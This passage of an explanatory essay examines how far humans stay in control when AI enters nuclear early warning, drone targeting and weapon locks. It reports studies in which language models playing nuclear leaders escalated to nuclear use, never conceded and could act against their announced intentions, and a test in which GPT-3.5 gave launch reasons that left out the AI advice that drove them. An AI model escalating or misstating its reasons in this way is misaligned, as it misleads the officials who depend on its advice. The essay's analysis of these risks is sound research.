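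AI could shorten w and b. If it saved three minutes, the president in the first case would have 15 minutes instead of 12, and could use the extra time to ask for another check. This is probably the best argument for using AI in early warning. But the president gains nothing if commanders respond to faster processing by expecting a faster decision. Isabelle Williams worries in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that AI could compress timelines until people have to rely on it to keep up.

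### What Petrov knew

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker near Moscow reported that an American intercontinental missile was heading for the Soviet Union, and later reported four more. Petrov, the officer on duty, was a lieutenant colonel and engineer whose job was to watch the Soviet early-warning satellites and notify his superiors of an attack. The false alarm came less than four weeks after the Soviet military had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard, and at a time when Soviet leaders feared that the United States was planning a surprise attack.

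Petrov doubted the warning. He had learned in training that an American first strike would be massive, so five missiles made little sense. The satellite system was new and he didn't fully trust it. After several minutes, ground radar had still not picked up anything. He judged the alarm to be false, although accounts differ on whether he notified his superiors. Investigators later found that an unusual alignment of sunlight, high clouds and the satellites' orbits had caused the false alarm.

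Some of Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm were better than others. Soviet radar could not see beyond the horizon, so it would have shown nothing early in the flight even if the missiles were real. The lack of a radar detection became useful evidence only once real missiles should have come into view. The small number of missiles was a stronger reason, but it depended on the assumption that the United States would open with a large attack. An enemy trying to kill the leadership before a larger attack might start with only a few missiles.

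Still, Petrov expected an attack to look a certain way, and that expectation did not come from the satellites. He also knew the satellites' weaknesses and had a second kind of sensor to check. If software merged the satellite and radar data into a single assessment of "attack likely", a modern officer might not notice that one of the two sensors had detected nothing. And if the software had been right for ten years, the officer would have less reason to check the separate readings.

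Petrov's superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for failing to record the incident in the military diary. He believed they could not reward him without punishing the influential people responsible for the faulty system. Any military that wants its officers to question machines has to avoid treating them this way, because other officers will hear about it.

### Why an accurate alarm can usually be wrong

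It can be rational to doubt a warning even when the system that produces it is very accurate. Suppose that in any given period the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 100,000. A warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks, and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of periods with no attack. Write p for the chance of an attack, d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate. The chance that an alarm is real is then

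P(attack, given an alarm) = p · d / (p · d + (1 − p) · f).

Ten million periods would contain about 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of about 10,099 alarms would be real, just under 1 per cent. Someone who hears that the system is "99 per cent accurate" could easily believe that 99 per cent of its alarms are real.

Better software that cut the false alarm rate to a tenth of its former level would be a great improvement, but about ten alarms in eleven would still be false.

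The result also depends heavily on p. In a severe crisis the chance of an attack might be 1 in 1,000, and then the original system's alarm would be real about half the time. An officer is therefore right to take politics into account, but AI may have shaped the officer's view of the politics too. If a language model has summarised the intelligence in alarming terms, and a related model then classifies a satellite signal as an attack, both could be misinterpreting the enemy's behaviour in the same way, even though the officer seems to have two separate reasons to believe an attack is under way.

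### Experiments on trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence or one's own judgement contradicts it. An experiment for an undergraduate thesis tested for it by putting 113 people in a position much like Petrov's. They read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, participants saw 25 early-warning indicators and had a minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

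One group saw only the indicators. A second group also received risk assessments, supposedly from an AI system, which were reasonable in all four practice scenarios. The third group also received assessments, but one of those in practice was obviously wrong. In the final scenario, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

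| Group | Launched a nuclear strike in the final scenario |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable | 31.4% |
| AI that had made one obvious mistake | 9.1% |

The groups with and without AI saw the same indicators, so the advice seems to have more than tripled the number of launches. The numbers are small, with roughly eleven people launching in the second group compared with three and four in the others. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and no group received the same warning from a confident human analyst, whom people might have trusted just as much. Even so, the experiment is close to a direct test of nominal control, and for roughly a fifth of the people with a reliable AI, the advice appears to have determined whether they launched.

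Seeing the AI make one mistake removed the effect. But the final warning was always wrong, so the experiment could not show whether people who had learned to distrust the AI would also ignore a correct warning.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, with a description of how thoroughly the adviser had been tested, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the suggestion was right.

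When the adviser was an AI, people who knew least about AI had about a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer. The chance was 25 per cent for those with moderate knowledge and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. The pattern is plausible, but the differences are modest and there were few real experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer was also not always a mistake, because the AI was sometimes right.

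*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the results of giving the same test in 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compares the cadets with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. On the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the civilians. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

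This is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may be the reason, though they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent, and they took the test three years later, when many more people had used AI. Identifying an aircraft's wing shape is also far simpler than judging whether a nuclear attack is under way.

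Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high, because they counted anyone who did not change their answer as rejecting the advice, and the number of trials suggests that this included people who were already right. Distrust can be deadly, though. Kahn and colleagues say that the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew disregarded it and shot the plane down. Horowitz and Kahn give an example of the opposite problem from 2003, when faulty automated identification by Patriot air-defence systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

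Telling people to trust machines less would therefore prevent some accidents and cause others. They need to know when a particular system is likely to be wrong, which becomes harder as it improves. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear work and finds that experts who use highly accurate systems check less for themselves and become less likely to notice when those systems fail. A nuclear warning system is an extreme case, since an officer may spend a career without seeing it make a serious mistake.

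### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

If leaders are going to receive advice from language models, it matters what the models tend to recommend. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Only some of the games had a deadline.

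| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use | 86% of games | 79% | 64% |
| Reached a threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | Never | Once, by choice | Twice, after simulated accidents |
| Won without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Won with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory move any of them chose was to return to the starting position, which they did in 6.9 per cent of actions. Nuclear threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions.

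GPT-5.2's behaviour is the most relevant to a missile warning. It reached tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one of those with a deadline, after 18 turns of mostly restrained play, it ordered a large nuclear campaign on turn 19 and described it as "strictly limited to military targets". Someone who had tested the model only in open-ended crises might have thought it a cautious adviser. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the stories, though a real missile warning would also combine a deadline with a frightening situation.

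The simulation was also biased towards escalation. To represent accidents, it sometimes replaced a model's nuclear-level action with a more severe one, but never with a milder one. According to *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique published on the forum LessWrong under a mock headline, each such action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being replaced by one that was one to three steps more severe, and this happened 46 times in the 21 games. Accidents caused two of the three all-out wars, and those two games ended at once, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to explain that it had chosen a less severe action. The critique also points out that even the most aggressive model reached tactical nuclear use or worse in at most 11 per cent of its individual actions. This is consistent with the percentages in the table, where a single nuclear strike in a long game is enough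 to count.

In 95 per cent of the games, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which includes alerts and demonstrations that involve no attack. Many people wrongly took this figure to be the share of games in which AI used nuclear weapons.

Earlier exercises had broadly similar results. Payne recounts that Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models were significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was described. The undergraduate thesis also reports results for two older models in the North Korean scenarios. When the supposedly reliable AI recommended a strike, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs out of ten and GPT-4 in four out of ten.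 Neither launched in the final scenario without that advice. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 did not mention the AI's warning in its reasons. An official who asked such a model to justify its recommendation could therefore get a misleading answer.

These simulations can show, before anyone relies on a model, that a deadline or a few words of description changes its behaviour. They cannot show how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government. Payne's models played leaders in a contest that somebody had to win, whereas an adviser might be told to prevent a war. The simulation also had no president who could reject the recommendation. A better test of advice would put current models and experienced officials in the same exercise and compare their decisions with those of officials working without AI.

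### Is a person in the loop enough?

Williams thinks that keeping a human in the loop is important but insufficient. AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and other work around nuclear weapons, and she is unsure what meaningful control would be if decision makers depend on its assessments. Slovic and Lin agree, and add that even accurate information can't guarantee a sensible decision from a leader who is frightened or fixed on a single goal. They want institutions to restrain leaders' worst impulses when AI adds to the pressure.

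In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, is more worried about leaving a useful tool unused. He also wants people to keep the launch decision, but he wants the Pentagon to build models of Chinese leaders to predict how China would respond to American attacks. In his example, the United States destroys a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear attack on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the forecast as one input among others.

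Peters argues that if AI can predict an adversary's reactions better than people can, it is irresponsible not to use it. But it is hard to find out whether it can. Checking a forecast of 10 per cent requires many similar cases, to see whether the event happened in about a tenth of them, and there are no cases of one nuclear power destroying another's naval base. Peters could fairly reply that human experts have the same problem, and that a president has to rely on somebody's guess. But "10 per cent" looks like a measurement, while an adviser who says "probably not" is obviously guessing. In the North Korean experiment, a figure of 67 per cent swayed many people even though they also had other evidence.

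Peters's article repeats the mistaken claim that AI used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of Payne's simulated conflicts. His argument doesn't depend on that number, but if a specialist with time to check the original can miss such an error, a president with ten minutes to decide certainly could too.

The proposal makes more sense for planning in peacetime. Analysts could use a model to find reactions they had overlooked, spend weeks challenging its answers and discard its percentages. Peters also wants it available "during moments of the most acute crisis", when nobody would have time for that.

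### Testing the remedies

Williams's main remedy is the nuclear fail-safe review, a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of nuclear weapons and related systems to make them as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Reviewers could trace where AI enters the information that reaches a leader, which would expose many of the indirect routes described above. Few people have the combined expertise this would require, because those who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI, Williams notes.

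A review in 1982 might well have found that the Soviet satellite system had too little to check its warnings against, though it probably would not have predicted the exact alignment of sunlight and clouds that caused the false alarm. Reviews are better at finding that kind of weakness than at predicting a particular error. Software updates also make reviews outdated, so governments would need to repeat at least part of the review after each major change.

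The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a risk assessment before the Pentagon adopts an AI tool. Testers would measure how often it confabulates under realistic conditions, attack it as an enemy might, and watch operators use it while tired, distracted or under pressure. Watching operators is especially valuable because most accuracy tests leave them out. But the memo would have STRATCOM, the nuclear forces' command, help write and apply the standards. STRATCOM knows the work best, but it is also the customer for these tools, so an outside body should have the power to reject any of them.

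If a system goes through 3,000 independent test periods without a false alarm, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its false alarm rate is below about 1 in 1,000 test periods. Peacetime provides plenty of quiet periods for such tests, but no nuclear attacks and few severe crises. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies this difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to ensuring that AI is safe for nuclear decisions.

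Independent sensors offer more protection. In the earlier example, one alarm meant about a 1 per cent chance of a real attack. If a second sensor with the same accuracy also raises an alarm, and the two never fail for the same reason, the chance rises to about 91 per cent. But if the cause of a false alarm in the first sensor also sets off the second 10 per cent of the time, the chance after two alarms is only about 9 per cent. Soviet engineers reduced the risk of another alarm like Petrov's by checking the satellites against one in a different orbit, where the same reflection was unlikely to appear.

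AI could undo some of this benefit. A program that merges data from hundreds of sensors can make the same mistake with all of it, however different the sensors are. Officers should therefore be able to see what each type of sensor detected before the software combined the data. AI might also help by spotting unusual readings that reveal a faulty sensor, as Agahi describes.

More time would help with almost every problem in this section, because it lets people check the evidence and recover from their first reaction. A group of Nobel laureates has called on nuclear-armed states to allow more time to judge whether information is reliable and whether to use force, according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. The laureates also want at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons.

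Faster software can add a few minutes at most. A government gains much more time by giving up the option of launching its silo missiles before the enemy's warheads land. A real attack might then destroy those missiles, so the government needs submarines or other forces that would survive and could retaliate later. With such forces, a president who receives a warning can wait to see whether warheads land, and doesn't have to decide whether the warning is false, as it was in 1983.

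## Withholding authority over drones and other conventional weapons

A president with submarines in reserve can wait before answering a nuclear warning, but a drone crew often has to act quickly because the target may drive under trees within a minute or the enemy may jam the video. Governments have made no promise about conventional strikes as firm as the ones about nuclear launch, and software already does much of the work involved in these strikes.

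### The steps in a strike

To carry out an attack, people or machines must find a possible target, identify it, select it, approve the attack and release the weapon, and they may have to abort if circumstances change. In Ukraine, people still do most of this. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, it takes a crew of three to six people to hit one target with one small drone. A pilot flies the drone, another operator monitors the sensors and jamming, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack.

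US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons divides the steps in using a weapon between people and machines. Its "semi-autonomous" category is the closest it comes to a human in the loop, but it leaves many of those steps to the machine.

| Step | In a typical drone mission today | Can a semi-autonomous American weapon do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Crew watch video and other sensors | Yes |
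| Identify | Crew, often with recognition software | Yes |
| Select | Commander or pilot picks this particular vehicle | No |
| Approve | Commander gives the order | No, though the directive treats this as part of selecting |
| Release | Pilot drops the bomb or flies into the target | Yes, including the choice of moment |
| Abort | Pilot turns away, if the link still works | In part: it must stop or ask if it can't keep to the operator's limits |

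Software may spot a truck, label it as military, show it to the operator, time the shot and steer the missile. The operator only has to select the truck. If the operator accepts whatever the screen suggests, automation bias can make this a choice in name only.

An operator may also select a group of targets. The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of tanks as a selected group, but not every tank of a certain model. A weapon sent to attack any tank of that model is autonomous, because it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

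### What Russian and Ukrainian systems do

Russia's V2U attack drone has gone furthest across that line. Ukraine's military intelligence agency examined the drone in 2025 and reported that it uses a commercial Nvidia computing module to search for and choose targets by itself. CSIS calls the V2U fully autonomous but also writes that nobody has fielded true "end-to-end" autonomy, meaning a drone that receives a goal and works out the route, the target and the method of attack. Both statements can be true if the V2U does the selecting and releasing but people still plan much of the mission. Ukraine routinely uses automatic target recognition and navigation assistance.

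Ukraine's Delta system works at an earlier stage, helping people find and identify targets and keeping track of whose drone is where, while commanders still order the attacks. Volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines data from drones, satellites, acoustic detectors and civilians who report sightings through a chatbot, and it uses AI to analyse live video.

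CSIS expects this kind of targeting software to eventually run the whole sequence from detection to the choice of weapon, and wants the Pentagon to regulate it as a weapon in its own right. This is a good proposal because Directive 3000.09 excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". An official could therefore class a targeting program as an information tool and the drone that flies to its coordinates as an ordinary guided weapon. Neither would then get the scrutiny meant for autonomous weapons, even though together they select and attack targets without a person.

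### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current version of the directive dates from January 2023. It mainly requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Judgment over the use of force is broader than approval of each shot. A commander who decides where to switch a weapon on, for how long and against what kind of object could plausibly meet the standard without ever seeing the targets.

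The detailed conditions are stricter. Developers must test the weapon against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Operators must be able to understand what the weapon will do and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

A new autonomous weapon also needs two rounds of approval. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide whether formal development can start. Before troops receive the weapon, it needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The officials check the design, the test results, the training and a legal review. If engineers later change the algorithms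 or the intended targets substantially, the weapon needs both approvals again.

Several kinds of weapon skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they aim at objects and not at people;
- systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", and the directive sets no time limit on the waiver.

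Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon office that receives the applications, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Officials still describe it differently. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official claims that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive has no such requirement, and Horowitz has complained about this misconception since leaving the Pentagon.

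It is hard to know how well the review works. FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that, shortly before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or the prospect of facing three senior officials deterred people. The Pentagon has since disclosed little about which weapons it reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Human Rights Watch called the 2023 version an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The 2023 version is a weak way to withhold authority from machines, since it mainly sets out how officials may grant it.

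### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. By early December there was no public report of an update, so the 2023 version appears to remain in force. Some of the new policy may never become public, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also orders a classified annex.

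The memorandum offers conflicting evidence about what the update will contain. It requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action, which is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop. But it also tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a general who wants to deploy quickly might well consider a two-stage review one of them. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) warns clients that the update could radically change the American approach. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends a more modest change. It calls for tighter definitions because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. These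 definitions determine which weapons the three officials review.

### Geneva and the Autonomous Warfare Command

International rules are further off. On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states, agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, but left open whether it would be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States both want fewer limits on developing such weapons, and that advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction over the years.

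The convention works by consensus, so any one member can block a text. ABC News quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the result a "significant achievement" while acknowledging that others might view it less favorably. Brazil and six other countries had tried to open negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, but failed. The 100 countries could write a treaty among themselves, as others did with landmines, but that would leave out the states that make many of the weapons.

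The United States is reorganising its forces around drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and an internal memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as its start date. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass a law in time.

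The approved mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy targets that cost more than the drones. The published wording does not mention human judgment, but Directive 3000.09 still binds the new commander, as it does all combatant commanders. However, a commander whose success depends on the number and price of drones will have reasons to ask for waivers. If both timetables hold, the command will be operating before diplomats finish their text.

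### Can a supplier refuse?

The company that makes an AI model can also try to withhold authority. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and allowed military use of its model Claude, except for mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human control. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon demanded permission for every lawful use. When Anthropic refused, the government labelled it a risk to the military supply chain, told federal agencies to cut ties with it and barred military contractors from dealing with it.

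Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that the best current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. The government focused on who should decide. The June memorandum requires that no company be able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on. Both positions are reasonable. Amodei was well placed to know how often his company's model fails. But few democracies would want a private firm to be able to switch off a weapon during a battle, and the firm's next chief executive might use that power for worse reasons.

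The courts have disagreed. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government's measures were unlawful retaliation and called them "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for the supply-chain label and upheld it, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). This did not overturn Lin's decision, because the Washington court doesn't hear appeals from California. Anthropic was still considering its next step.

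Even a complete victory in court would not have kept AI out of autonomous weapons. Lin's order left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and buy from another company, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day of the break in February. The extract it published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. This limit is weaker than Anthropic's because the department policy, Directive 3000.09, has no general requirement for human control, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

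A simple model shows how quickly the power of a refusal shrinks. If each of n suitable suppliers refuses with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that all of them refuse is

P = rⁿ.

If r is 80 per cent, the limit holds 80 per cent of the time with one supplier and 33 per cent of the time with five. If the threat of a blacklist lowers r to 50 per cent, the limit holds only 3 per cent of the time with five suppliers. The June memorandum affects both the number of suppliers and r, since it directs agencies to bring in models from multiple vendors and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Companies watch one another, so their refusals are not independent, and a joint stand by the leading developers would hold better than the formula suggests. It still wouldn't cover open-weight models, which the Pentagon can run without anyone's permission.

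A refusal can still delay the buyer or force it to use a worse model, and this refusal also turned a contract term into a public argument. Refusing matters most for software that analyses intelligence and proposes targets, where the strongest language models have an advantage. A drone that recognises vehicles needs only a much smaller vision program on a cheap chip, so it can be built without any leading AI company.

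### Why this limit is harder to hold than the nuclear one

Jamming is the most serious difficulty. Most drones depend on a continuous radio link to their operator, and many crash or drift away when the enemy breaks it. Let s be the chance that a piloted drone hits its target with a working link, j the chance that the link fails first, and a the chance that an autonomous drone hits. A commander who cares only about hits will prefer autonomy when

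a > s · (1 − j).

Suppose s is 80 per cent and j is 60 per cent. The piloted drone then succeeds 32 per cent of the time, so an autonomous drone that hits its target half the time looks much better. The formula doesn't account for what the autonomous drone hits when it misses its target, and in a desperate war a commander may ignore that too. Jamming also prevents a supervisor from aborting a strike, so a human on the loop is no substitute for a pilot.

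As a compromise, the operator can select the target while the link works, and the drone homes in on it if the link then fails. A person has still chosen that particular target, so the weapon remains semi-autonomous. This deals with jamming in the last stretch of the flight, where it is often worst, but it doesn't help a drone that loses contact before anyone has seen a target.

The number of drones is a weaker reason to give up human approval of strikes than it first appears. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and CSIS concludes that only software can relieve the crews. But most of the crews' work is flying and preparing the drones. If an army carries out 10,000 strikes a day and an officer spends one minute approving each, approval takes about 167 hours a day, or 21 officers working eight-hour shifts. An army could automate nearly everything else and keep this step, provided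 that the link to the drone works and a minute is enough to judge what is on the screen.

Speed matters mainly in defence. The crew of a ship under attack from dozens of missiles doesn't have a minute to consider each one, which is why the directive exempts supervised defensive systems from senior review. Because those systems shoot at missiles and drones, their mistakes usually do less harm than mistakes in an attack on a town. They can still kill people, as when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

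Nuclear weapons are also scarce and difficult to make, and only nine countries have them. Almost any army and many armed groups can get a drone with a commercial computing module. Checking that such a drone waits for approval is as hard as checking a nuclear launch system, and there are hundreds of thousands of these drones.

If McGuire is right that launch crews would obey a valid order anyway, a nuclear power gives up very little by keeping AI out of the launch decision. But an army may lose battles every week because it doesn't let AI select drone targets. CSIS argues against "indefinite caution" by the United States while Russia learns from each attack. Russia can make the same argument about Ukraine and the United States, and each side's restraint depends on its rival's, which it can't check.

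### Would autonomous weapons be more careful?

Some defenders of autonomy think it would spare civilians. A machine isn't frightened, tired or angry, and it can take an extra second to look because nobody dies if the enemy shoots it down first. It can also break off an attack when a child walks into view, even if jamming has cut off its pilot. The realistic alternative is often an artillery barrage or a minefield, and mines kill civilians and soldiers indiscriminately. (Directive 3000.09 excludes mines.) According to the June memorandum, AI is also expected to allow precise operations that "minimize harm to civilians".

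The argument is strongest for objects with a distinctive shape in places where few civilians go. Suppose a drone recognises every military truck but mistakes 1 per cent of civilian trucks for military ones. In an area with five military trucks and 500 civilian ones, it will identify ten trucks as military, and half of them will be civilian. On a stretch of front that civilians have left, the same drone will make almost no such mistakes. So limiting where and when the drone operates may protect civilians more than making it more accurate would.

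Recognising people is much harder. A soldier who is surrendering and one who is about to shoot may look alike to a camera, and so may a farmer with a shovel and a military engineer. The enemy will also try to exploit the program's weaknesses with decoys and disguises. Another pilot may not repeat a human pilot's mistake, but a thousand drones with the same software will repeat an error until somebody notices and corrects it. It is also unclear whom to hold responsible for such mistakes, which is one of Human Rights Watch's main objections.

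Autonomous drones could also kill more civilians overall even if each strike killed fewer. If they killed half as many civilians per strike but led armies to carry out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths would rise by 50 per cent. Armies could help settle whether autonomous drones are more discriminating by publishing how often piloted and autonomous drones hit the wrong target under similar conditions. Until armies do, it is reasonable to hope that autonomous drones will be more discriminating when attacking tanks and radars in empty country, but that hope is a poor basis for letting them choose which people to kill.

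## Locks that need several people to open

A drone crew may have only seconds to act, but a nuclear weapon can sit unused for decades, so its owners have time to lock it properly. American engineers have worked on such locks since about 1960, and their work is the most developed example of a human-only failsafe, a lock that only people, not software, can open.

Nuclear weapons insiders call their standard the "always/never rule". According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear weapons, a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and never detonate for any other reason. Most of the difficulty is in meeting both requirements at once.

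### From the guarded room to the detonator

Around 1960 Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited NATO bases with members of Congress. They found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft that were ready to fly, with only one young American sentry to stop an allied pilot from taking off with them. Agnew and others pressed for a lock on the weapon itself.

The result was the permissive action link, or PAL, which keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters a code held by people elsewhere. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, describes a system that requires two different codes, entered at or nearly the same time, so that no single person can arm the weapon. Later PALs take codes of up to 12 digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong entries. A 12-digit code has a trillion possible values, so a thief with ten guesses would have a one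 in 100 billion chance of finding it. A more intelligent thief would have the same chance, because a random code has no pattern to infer.

People must reach the weapon before they can enter a code, and the two-person rule requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to it. Both must have passed checks of their background, health and work record, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Supervisors keep reviewing them and remove anyone who no longer meets the standard.

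The remaining locks are inside the weapon. Engineers put the parts that fire it behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity, including lightning. Two switches called strong links control whether a firing signal can pass through the barrier. One unlocks only on a signal of human intent, a particular pattern of long and short electrical pulses. The weapon doesn't store this pattern, so a person has to supply it from outside. The other unlocks only after sensors such as accelerometers have registered the conditions of real delivery, which for a ballistic missile's warhead include leaving the atmosphere and falling back into it. The barrier also contains weak links, which are parts that the weapon needs in order to fire. In a fire or a crash, they fail before the strong links do, which leaves the weapon unable to fire.

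The Department of Defense requires the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to stay below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in any credible accident.

Strong links guard mainly against accidents, though. A strong link responds to a pattern of pulses, whether an officer or a computer sends it. People remain necessary only as long as nobody gives a computer the pattern and a connection to the input. The trajectory sensor has a similar limit. It will stop a bomb from exploding in a warehouse, but an unauthorised missile launch would activate it just as an authorised one would.

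Some American weapons also have a mechanism that lets people disable the warhead by hand, and some have one that detects tampering and wrecks critical parts without anyone's approval. So a weapon may be ruined without human involvement, even though arming it takes people at several points. This makes sense for dangerous equipment that has an obvious safe state, but a power grid doesn't have one.

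### Why "always" conflicts with "never"

A lock designed to stop unauthorised launches can also block an authorised one. If a missile crew needs a code from headquarters and the enemy destroys headquarters first, the crew can't fire its missiles. Planners can keep the code in more places, but then more people can leak or misuse it.

An article in War on the Rocks argues that no command system can combine the flexibility that war requires with tight control over nuclear weapons. American controls focus on the period before the president has authorised any use of the weapons, but the article warns that unauthorised launch becomes a greater danger after a first limited strike. Permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on the weapons, are mainly for transit and storage.

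People who operate a weapon may also decide which half of the rule matters more. The best-known example is a disputed account of the Minuteman, the missile in America's underground silos. Bruce Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, partly as a Minuteman launch officer, according to the National Park Service. He later said that the code to unlock the missiles was 00000000 until 1977, and that all the crews knew it. President Kennedy had ordered stronger controls in 1962. By Blair's account, the Air Force installed the lock and then set it so that it could never delay a launch.

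The Air Force denied this. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the House Armed Services Committee demanded an explanation, and the military replied that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

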